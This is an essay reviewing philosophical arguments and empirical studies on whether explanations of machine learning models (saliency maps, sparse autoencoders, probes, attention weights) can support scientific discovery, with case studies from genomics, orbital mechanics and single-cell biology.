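According to Oh and Jin, a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to justify a how-actually explanation. They can contribute to a how-possibly explanation, but even that requires some outside support, because a faithful description of a model may include accidents of its training data. This support can come from existing theory, from similar systems that scientists already understand, or from the prospect of a test. By this standard, fragment length is a reasonable candidate hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease, because it fits what biologists know about DNA packaging and researchers can test it on new blood samples. Weilert and colleagues intervened on the phenomenon itself by editing living cells, which supports a how-actually claim, at least at the two sites they edited.

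### Evidence in place of transparency

Sullivan thinks people can learn from a model that isn't transparent. In her view, understanding is blocked by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Like Oh and Jin, she uses a pair of programs with identical outputs. Both calculate factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but one puts off the multiplications until the end while the other keeps a running product. A climate scientist whose model includes factorials doesn't need to know which program it uses. Sullivan concludes that scientists can often ignore a model's inner workings, while Oh and Jin conclude from such pairs that the inner workings can't reveal the phenomenon's structure. These conclusions are compatible, and both make evidence from outside the model decisive.

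The philosopher Juan Durán defends a related position called computational reliabilism, which holds that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can explain the process. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, lists the three kinds of evidence for reliability that Durán accepts: the technical quality of the algorithm, its grounding in scientific theory and expert assessment, and its acceptance by scientific communities. Oh and Jin agree with Durán that predictions can be justified this way. For example, a doctor can be justified in believing a well-tested classifier's prediction of high HbA1c. But the classifier's reliability doesn't justify any belief about how high blood sugar affects the eyelids.

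### Philosophers who defend explanation methods

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, which appeared two years before the paper with Jin, is much more optimistic. In it, Oh argued that explanations of a model can produce scientific knowledge even though they only approximate the model, as long as researchers state the limits of the approximation and test the resulting claims.

Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. The best model relied less on beta cells, which make insulin and dominate most accounts of the disease, than on two other cell types and nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found that fat cells lay closer to the hormone-producing islets in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. Oh calls this a genuine contribution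 to understanding how the disease develops. The finding does more than describe the model, because it rests on measured distances, but it is still an association. The proposed mechanism, in which fat cells send signals that impair the islets, remains a how-possibly explanation.

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, also hold that explanation methods can advance science, provided researchers turn the results into testable hypotheses. They consider a test good when rival hypotheses predict different results. For example, when Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, a vital force in the pollen might have been the cause. He then saw lifeless particles jiggle too, which a vital force could not explain.

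Boge and Mosig apply this standard to heat maps for microsatellite instability, the DNA repair defect that the MoPaDi researchers also studied. The maps highlighted regions rich in mucus, a known feature of these tumors. Boge and Mosig point out that researchers relied almost entirely on existing theory to interpret the maps, so the maps couldn't also serve as a new test of that theory.

Their preferred example comes from drug research. Chemists wanted to know why some compounds act on two particular targets in the body and others on only one. They trained models to tell the two groups apart and used Shapley values to find the atoms that mattered most to the predictions. In several compounds, these atoms together formed the structure of caffeine. The chemists searched the literature and found an earlier study, of different molecules, in which compounds built around caffeine acted on both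 targets.

Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection between caffeine and the double effect is the only reasonable explanation left. The independent study makes it unlikely that this connection is an accident of the original sample. They also make the stronger claim that caffeine causes the effect. Establishing this would require a comparison with similar compounds that lack caffeine, which they propose as a next step.

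### "XAI for science" and its referee

Mengaldo has proposed a general procedure called "XAI for science" (XAI stands for explainable AI). Researchers take a model that predicts better than existing theory and extract the "machine view", meaning the data the model relied on. They then compare this with what experts believe, which gives them more reason to trust the model where the two agree and something to investigate where they differ. The machine view has to be accurate, reproducible and understandable to experts.

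In Mengaldo's illustration, a network predicts heatwaves in the Indochina Peninsula. According to a language model's interpretation of the resulting maps, the network relied mainly on rising temperatures and, to a lesser extent, on high pressure and water vapor, all of which meteorologists already knew were warning signs.

The proposal assumes that the model is causal, a premise that, in Oh and Jin's terms, reliability and faithfulness can't provide. Mengaldo acknowledges this problem, asking whether the network in the illustration really is causal and warning that spurious correlations could lead scientists to pursue wrong answers.

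The referee's report *Review of “Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science”* found Mengaldo's paper too optimistic. Mengaldo had written that comparing the human and machine views leads either to nothing new or to a discovery. The referee added a third outcome, false knowledge, and asked how scientists would recognize it. The comparison also can't reveal why the machine treated certain data as important, only why people think it did.

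Mengaldo suggested that explanations might reduce the risks that Messeri and Crockett describe, but the referee replied that explanations could strengthen all three illusions. Once scientists have an explanation, they may see no reason to investigate further, which strengthens the illusion of explanatory depth. Explanation methods are themselves AI methods, so they leave out hypotheses that AI can't test. Their results also look objective even though they depend on one dataset. These effects are plausible, but the referee offers no data, and experiments with people would be needed to measure how often they occur.

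### Useful and deceptive simplifications

An explanation simple enough to follow has to leave something out. Replying to critics who call such explanations false, Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that falsehood alone is no objection, because science relies on idealizations, or deliberate distortions. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted. At low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so the law helps people see what does matter. In contrast, a Dutch government institute built a model of nitrogen pollution in which pollution from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while pollution from farms spread much farther. The limit on road pollution saved computing time, but it shifted too much of the blame onto farms, and the institute later removed it.

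The gas law distorts only things that make no difference to the question, and the nitrogen model distorted something that did. Sullivan turns this contrast into a series of checks for explanations of AI models:

1. What is the explanation for?
2. Does this way of simplifying suit that purpose, and what justifies it?
3. Does the explanation pass an explicit test that it has kept whatever makes a difference?
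4. Do the people who use it understand its limits?

The third check could require the simplified version to give the same output as the model for every input. Alternatively, it could require that the model's output stay the same when the features the simplified version treats as irrelevant are removed. Sullivan finds that SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, probably fail this check. In a comparison she cites, even the best method matched its model only about 85% of the time. Other researchers built models for which SHAP and LIME did not reveal the most important feature.

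Counterfactual explanations tend to fail when they are used for the wrong purpose. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant mainly because of her gender. Telling her to pay off some debt may be good advice, since she can act on it, but it would be deceptive as an explanation of the rejection. Scientists can make a similar mistake with a counterfactual that describes a disease classifier well but ignores how the features depend on one another in the world. To reason about the disease itself, they need causal knowledge that the counterfactual doesn't contain.

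Sullivan judges these methods on the assumption that they are meant to simplify in the way the gas law does. They might do better if treated as a set of partial models that compensate for one another's weaknesses, but researchers would then need a rule for what to do when the methods disagree.

### Remaining disagreements

All these philosophers accept that a claim about the phenomenon needs evidence from the phenomenon. They disagree about how much people can understand from such evidence without knowing what the model has learned. Boge and Mosig use the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes from sequences. Much evidence connects it to real proteins, so its link uncertainty is low, and biologists have learned a lot from it about which shapes exist. Yet it hasn't explained why proteins fold as they do. Boge and Mosig conclude that scientists also need to know what information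 the model found in the data, but not how it computes with that information. They add that Sullivan may agree, if she meant models combined with explanation methods.

Sullivan has since qualified her position. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that scientists need both stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model when mistakes would be more harmful. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) challenges her comparison of machine learning models with toy models such as Schelling's, and treats machine learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without representing what produces them.

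Accounts also differ on how much credit the explanation deserves when a hypothesis turns out to be right. Oh argued in 2024 that explanation methods take an active part in producing knowledge. Oh and Jin later argued that the justification comes from outside the chain. If they are right, the test on 25 people would support the fragment-length hypothesis just as strongly if Goodfire had guessed it.

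That seems right about the test, but a hypothesis can deserve more or less confidence before anyone tests it. If hypotheses drawn from explanations usually survived testing, a new one would deserve more confidence than a guess. None of these philosophers reports how often such hypotheses survive.

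## Tests of whether explanations describe the model

If an explanation misdescribes the model, a hypothesis based on it may be little better than a guess. Researchers can check for this with a null test, in which they apply the explanation method to a network that has learned nothing. If the resulting explanation looks as good as the one for the trained network, a good-looking explanation is not evidence that the trained network learned anything.

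Méloux and colleagues compare this to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. Controls are easier to run on neural networks, because researchers can make as many untrained copies as they need.

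### Heat maps of randomized networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied null tests to heat maps. They replaced the weights of a classifier of everyday photographs with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back until no trained weights remained. After each stage, they redrew the heat map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map.

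In a second test, on smaller networks, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained each network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They point out that a heat map of a CT scan could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis if the map stayed the same after the diagnoses were shuffled at random.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result with random weights |
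|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change in the pixel | Passes: the map changes |
| GradCAM | Gradients at a late layer, which give a coarse map of regions | Passes |
| Integrated Gradients; gradient times input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value or its distance from a reference | Mixed: the signs change, but the outline remains |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Fails: the map hardly changes |
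| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Fails |

The result is mixed because multiplying by the pixel's value gives a black pixel a score of zero whatever the gradient is, so the object's shape remains visible even when the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, and its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps. A viewer who expects the network to have recognized a bird can easily take a bird-shaped outline as confirmation.

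Other researchers soon questioned these verdicts. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison takes account of the signs. Adebayo and colleagues' own measurements support this, since the correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The result therefore depends on whether users look at the signs.

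Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images for some of the failures. A handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map of a random network may highlight it too. They designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name only the object that belonged to a certain group. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on this task because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. They accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test is strict enough to rank methods.

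Binder and colleagues compared the methods by blurring patches of each image and checking whether the highest-scoring patches affected the output most. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the null test. The researchers attributed the reversal to two problems with the null test. First, pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, when only the top layers are randomized, the lower layers are unchanged. If those lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no network built on them will either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization.

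The maps from Guided Backpropagation still looked the same after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized every layer, so the point about lower layers can't explain everything, though Yona and Greenfeld's objection could explain this result. Researchers therefore can't discard a method just because it fails on one set of images, or trust it just because it passes. Comparing two trained networks can be more informative. In the study of macular edema, for example, two networks trained on the same photographs with different labels produced different heat maps, so the maps must have depended on what each network had learned.

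### Random networks as a baseline

Méloux and colleagues describe how to turn a null test into a statistical one. Researchers run the method on B randomized copies of the network and count the copies, k, that score at least as high as the trained network. Then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies reaches the trained network's score, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Even 20 copies can give a p below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

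They tried this on probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activity. Their probes used the language model BERT to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because a word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech and survives a pass through random layers.

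In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models, which are transformers (a type of neural network), with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each trained model and on three randomized versions of it, then had another language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, they showed the language model passages with certain words marked and asked it to judge from the description whether those words had activated the feature.

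For the largest Pythia model tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Standard measures of reconstruction were often similar too. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

This control suggests that random models score so well because they still receive the same numbers every time the word "lion" appears. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "lion", and such a feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models, but still to only one or a few in the random models. The description scores did not reflect this difference. A "lion" feature may even be a faithful account of what a random model does, so the null test shows only that a high score is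 not evidence of learning.

It is unclear how far this result extends beyond large language models. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for small Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Simon and Zou's autoencoder failed to find biological concepts in the shuffled copy of ESM-2. This may be because proteins use only about 20 kinds of amino acid, so a feature that just recognizes one of them won't match a label such as "binding site". Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average score as proof that autoencoders learn something from trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

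### Different random seeds

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If the features belong to the model, two autoencoders that differ only in their seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing each feature of one autoencoder with a feature of the other to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. Such a similarity is unlikely to arise by chance, because unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

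Two autoencoders trained on a small Pythia model, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder might never have seen the first feature.

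The figure of 30% is not typical of all autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with fewer features, longer training or the older design that uses a sparsity penalty, and they cite studies that found more than 90% overlap in smaller autoencoders. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can achieve consistency by choosing a suitable design and should measure it routinely. Their reported consistency of 0.80 is an average similarity between matched features, so it isn't directly comparable with the share of features that pass a threshold.

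Paulo and Belrose regard a set of features as one useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not as a list of the features the model really uses. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) explains how different sets of features could describe the same activity. Two surveyors can describe positions in the same flat field using different axes, one with axes pointing north and east, the other with axes pointing northeast and northwest. Both can describe every position in the field, even though none of their axes match.

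Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. Most features came back in nearly all the runs or in almost none. The unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, still covered much the same region of the model's activity as a group in each run. Removing a set of stable features damaged reconstruction and text prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers then pooled features from several runs and built new autoencoders from the most stable ones. After brief further training, these achieved almost the usual quality of reconstruction.

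This is reassuring for someone who wants to know what a model mostly does. It is less reassuring for someone looking for an undescribed pattern in scientific data, because the unstable features were also active less often, and a new pattern may well be rare. A feature that contributes little on average could still matter a great deal for the few patients or proteins in which it occurs.

Training sparse autoencoders on more data makes their features more consistent, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of activity from the language model Gemma 2 2B and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. They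 also proved that more data leads to the same features if, among other conditions, there is only one best set of features and training finds it. Nobody knows whether real models meet these conditions.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Heap and colleagues randomized the model and trained the autoencoder normally. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained model and made part of the autoencoder random.

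The researchers first tested autoencoders on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time to imitate a model's activity. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as in real models, four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

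For real language models, where nobody knows the right features, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting values. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed at their random starting values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. The table gives results for one common autoencoder design and one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

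| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the topic of a text. Guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing the features can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The fourth measure is how well a language model can describe the features. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the one with a nearly random decoder scored 0.88. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

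Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match full training, but this somewhat overstates the baselines' performance because their summary uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline was best on every measure. Across all their models and layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The editing score averages two things, whether the intended fact changed and whether the others stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 0.5, only slightly below the random decoder's 0.55.

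The nearly random decoder, the most impressive baseline, is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder could also learn when each feature should be active, which is what the descriptions are about. Partial learning probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, because editing still scored 0.68 when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to a learned direction.

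Korznikov and colleagues also probed with the five best features together, in case features carry meaning in groups that single-feature tests would miss. The best baseline still came within 3% to 8% of fully trained autoencoders. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

### Checks before trusting an explanation

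To test whether Pleiades, the DNA model from the Alzheimer's study, learned to represent fragment length, a researcher would first run the same probes and autoencoders on copies of the model with random weights. These methods might recover length from the copies too, since a fragment's length is just the number of letters in the input. To show that Pleiades learned it, the methods would have to recover length better from the trained model than from the copies, not just better than chance.

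The choice of null model depends on the claim. Comparing the trained model with one whose weights are all random shows whether training mattered at all. Keeping the trained embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the input) and randomizing the rest shows what the later layers add. Méloux and colleagues ran this second test on a small Pythia model, using place names. The embeddings alone predicted about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. To test whether a classifier's explanation reflects the disease labels, a researcher would shuffle the labels and retrain the classifier.

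Next, the researcher should retrain the autoencoder with several seeds and report how many of the important features reappear. If individual features don't reappear but the region they cover does, the claim should be about the region.

A feature's name also needs testing on inputs other than those that suggested it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with excellent description scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts. People compared texts that failed to activate a feature with the original examples and judged 79% of them indistinguishable, nearly the same as for real examples (83%), so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. A similar test for Pleiades would supply fragments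 of many lengths and check whether a "length" feature responds to all those it should.

Researchers often regard interventions as a stricter test than readable labels, because an intervention shows whether a feature affects the output. Interventions still need their own controls, since a nearly random decoder did as well as a fully trained one at editing, which is a type of intervention. In Simon and Zou's collagen experiment, the features that respond to any glycine served as the control. For Pleiades, the researcher could compare the effect of switching off the nine features that Goodfire identified with the effect of switching off nine others of similar strength.

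Even a well-controlled intervention may not rule out all but one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that a network can contain several pathways, each sufficient for the same output. Switching off one pathway may then leave the output unchanged, even though the network was using it, and two incompatible explanations may both pass the test. They recommend reporting all the explanations that fit.

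They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. A laboratory that will test fragment length on new blood samples anyway doesn't need to first prove that Pleiades relies on it. The checks are still worth running if they cost less than the samples.

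## Tests of whether the model has learned the mechanism behind its data

A model can predict well without having learned the mechanism, so an explanation of the model can pass all these checks and still not show how the phenomenon works. Researchers can test whether a model has learned the mechanism when they already know it, as with planetary orbits, or can probe it by experiment, as with genes.

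### A network that predicts orbits

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitational force, which also applied to problems that Kepler's ellipses couldn't solve. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

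They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On systems the network had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for; 1 is perfect.)

Vafa and colleagues then tested the network with what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. Someone who knows Newton's laws would generalize from the state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the planet and its sun, because these determine what happens next. The probe tests whether the network does the same.

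1. The researchers invent a task by choosing a random weighted sum of the quantities in the state, such as twice the planet's horizontal position minus its vertical speed. They calculate this sum for one moment in each of 100 orbits.
2. They take a copy of the trained network and fine-tune it on these 100 answers, which means training it a little further.
3. The copy predicts the answers for new orbits.
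4. The researchers repeat this with 100 invented tasks, starting from a fresh copy each time.
5. They take pairs of inputs and check how far apart the network's predictions are. They compare this with the predictions of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state and doesn't have to infer it.

The test compares the network's predictions for pairs of inputs instead of grading individual answers, because several rules can fit the same 100 examples. If the network generalizes from the state, its predictions for two inputs should be close whenever the oracle's are. But it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

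The same paper suggests how a network can predict well without tracking the state. Its networks for the board game Othello almost always chose legal moves. After they were fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, the boards they produced were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Training to predict the next move does little to make a network distinguish two boards with the same legal moves.

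### A nonsensical law of gravitation

Vafa and colleagues also tested the orbit network on force itself. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

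Next they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They ran a symbolic regression on the predictions, which means that a program searched for a short formula to fit them. They did this for five random samples and got five different formulas. Two of them were

F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂)

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

The second formula doesn't contain the distance. When the researchers ran the same search on an oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law in all five samples, so neither the data nor the search program caused the errors.

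Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That may read too much into the formulas, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and erratic predictions will produce different formulas for different samples. The result does show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

Repeating the test with a network trained on pairs of bodies of similar mass again gave a wrong formula. Three language models from 2025 also did poorly when they were given 10 of 450 force values and asked to predict the rest. But the models weren't told that the values were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced these three.

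### Replies to the orbit study

Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the network received its coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers, so neighboring bins began no more related than distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances reliably, let alone forces.

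They gave their own networks the coordinates directly and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use and probed its internal activity for the force and for the dimensions of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

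With a long memory, the network represented Kepler's ellipse most precisely, and with a short one, Newton's force. Some algebra shows why the short memory has this effect. For small time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions already has the first two terms and still needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

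This shows that a transformer can learn to represent the force under favorable conditions. The sun's mass never varied in these simulations, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. The researchers limited the network's memory to two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equation, and they knew to probe for force. Scientists studying an unknown mechanism would have neither advantage. The networks with longer memories made more accurate predictions, so a scientist who chose the best predictor would have chosen a network that represented the ellipse instead of the force.

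Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe on it. On systems outside the range of the training data, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning and 0.45 for a probe on the raw coordinates. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

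Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested a network that predicted simulated supernovas badly. A probe could hardly recover the gas's internal energy from it. After fine-tuning, the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.71, presumably because the network had learned the task from the fine-tuning examples.

Their objection is strongest for the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It is weaker for the nonsensical formulas, which came from fine-tuning on thousands of simulated systems with stars of many different masses. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their own probe contains 1/r² but also leftover terms, and the probe's force estimates were off by about 25% on average.

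Both results can be right, because the network may contain approximate information about force without using it to generalize. The orbit study shows that nearly perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the mechanism in a usable form. It tested one kind of network with one way of encoding positions, so it doesn't show that such networks can't learn mechanisms.

Later studies of other physical systems have had mixed results. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six video models on scenes in which an earthquake shakes the support of a hanging object. At least five of the six reproduced the motion in each of three increasingly difficult tests, although nothing in their training explicitly rewarded obeying physical laws. In the hardest test, five models followed the true motion when given the preceding two seconds, but only one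 did so when given a single frame. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a law and still fail because it misjudges the current state. In contrast, *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) reports that pretraining on other physical data made predictions worse in 37.5% of the tested combinations of network design and equation.

### Co-expression and regulation

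In biology, researchers seldom know the full mechanism, but they can test parts of it by experiment. A gene is active, or expressed, when the cell copies it into RNA. Single-cell sequencing measures the amount of RNA from each gene in each of thousands of cells. Two genes are co-expressed if their activity tends to rise and fall together. One gene regulates another if changing the first gene's activity changes the second's. Many regulators are transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the activity of other genes.

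Suppose gene A turns on both B and C. All three are then co-expressed, and a model can predict C from B very well. But if a biologist silences B, nothing happens to C, whereas silencing A affects both. It is hard to tell from undisturbed cells alone whether A or B controls C.

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on data from about 30 million cells each, mostly by predicting some genes' activity from that of others. Their attention weights determine how much the network uses information about one gene when it processes another. Some biologists have interpreted a high weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

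In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this interpretation in 37 analyses. Attention patterns in early layers reflected known protein interactions, and those in late layers reflected known regulatory links.

Kendiukhov then used experiments in which biologists had silenced one gene at a time and recorded which others changed. For each silenced gene, he ranked the other genes by their attention weights with it and checked whether the genes that had changed were at the top. He compared this with ranking by ordinary correlation, and with "gene-level" rankings based on a single property of each gene, such as how much its activity varies between cells. The table gives AUROC scores for Geneformer in two types of human cell.

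| Genes ranked by | Leukemia cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with the silenced gene | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with the silenced gene | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Variance | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The variance ranking is the same whichever gene the biologists silenced, so it contains no information about which genes regulate which. It scores well because some genes respond to almost any disturbance. The other gene-level rankings scored at least 0.81 in the leukemia cells, also well above attention. Kendiukhov's model combining the gene-level properties scored 0.895, and adding attention left this score essentially unchanged.

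The retinal cells are the most favorable case for attention, which clearly beat correlation there. But attention did worse than correlation in an experiment that activated genes instead of silencing them.

Kendiukhov also switched off attention heads, the units that calculate the weights. Disabling the 50 heads that best matched known regulatory links made no significant difference to the score, while disabling 20 random heads lowered it slightly, from 0.704 to 0.697. This is strong evidence against inferring regulation from attention weights, but the models could still represent regulation elsewhere.

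### Features that match known biology

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), Kendiukhov trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, producing more than 107,000 features. For each feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether unusually many of them belonged to the same group in a biological database. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one group, such as genes for cell division.

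Switching off a Geneformer feature typically affected the model's output more than twice as strongly for genes in the matching group as for other genes, so the features contribute to the model's predictions. But genes that work together also tend to be active together, so a model that had learned only co-expression could produce the same matches.

To test whether Geneformer had learned gene regulation, Kendiukhov gave it cells in which biologists had silenced one of 48 transcription factors, then recorded which features changed. If the model had learned what a factor regulates, those features should involve the factor's known targets. They did for only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2%), far below the 30% he had set as the criterion for success. Silencing most of the factors did change at least one feature, so the model detected a difference in the cells.

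Kendiukhov retrained the autoencoders on cells from more tissues, in case the leukemia cells lacked variety. The number rose to 5 of 48, but none of the original three was among them, which suggests that chance played a large part. He concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer. But even with the retraining, a model that had learned some regulation might have scored poorly, because the database lists only a fraction of real regulatory links, each silenced gene was represented by 20 cells, and on average fewer than three features responded.

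In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on the incomplete database by simulating cells with 128 genes and a regulatory network they had designed. They trained a version of scGPT on these cells, fine-tuned it on the effects of changing single genes, and used feature attributions to score possible links between genes. As a control, they rewired the true network 999 times while keeping each gene's number of links the same.

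One kind of attribution matched the direct links in the true network modestly but significantly better than those in the rewired networks (p = 0.001). It didn't show whether a link raised or lowered activity. Changes measured directly in the simulated cells matched the true network much better, so the data contained information about regulation that the model's predictions and attributions did not capture.

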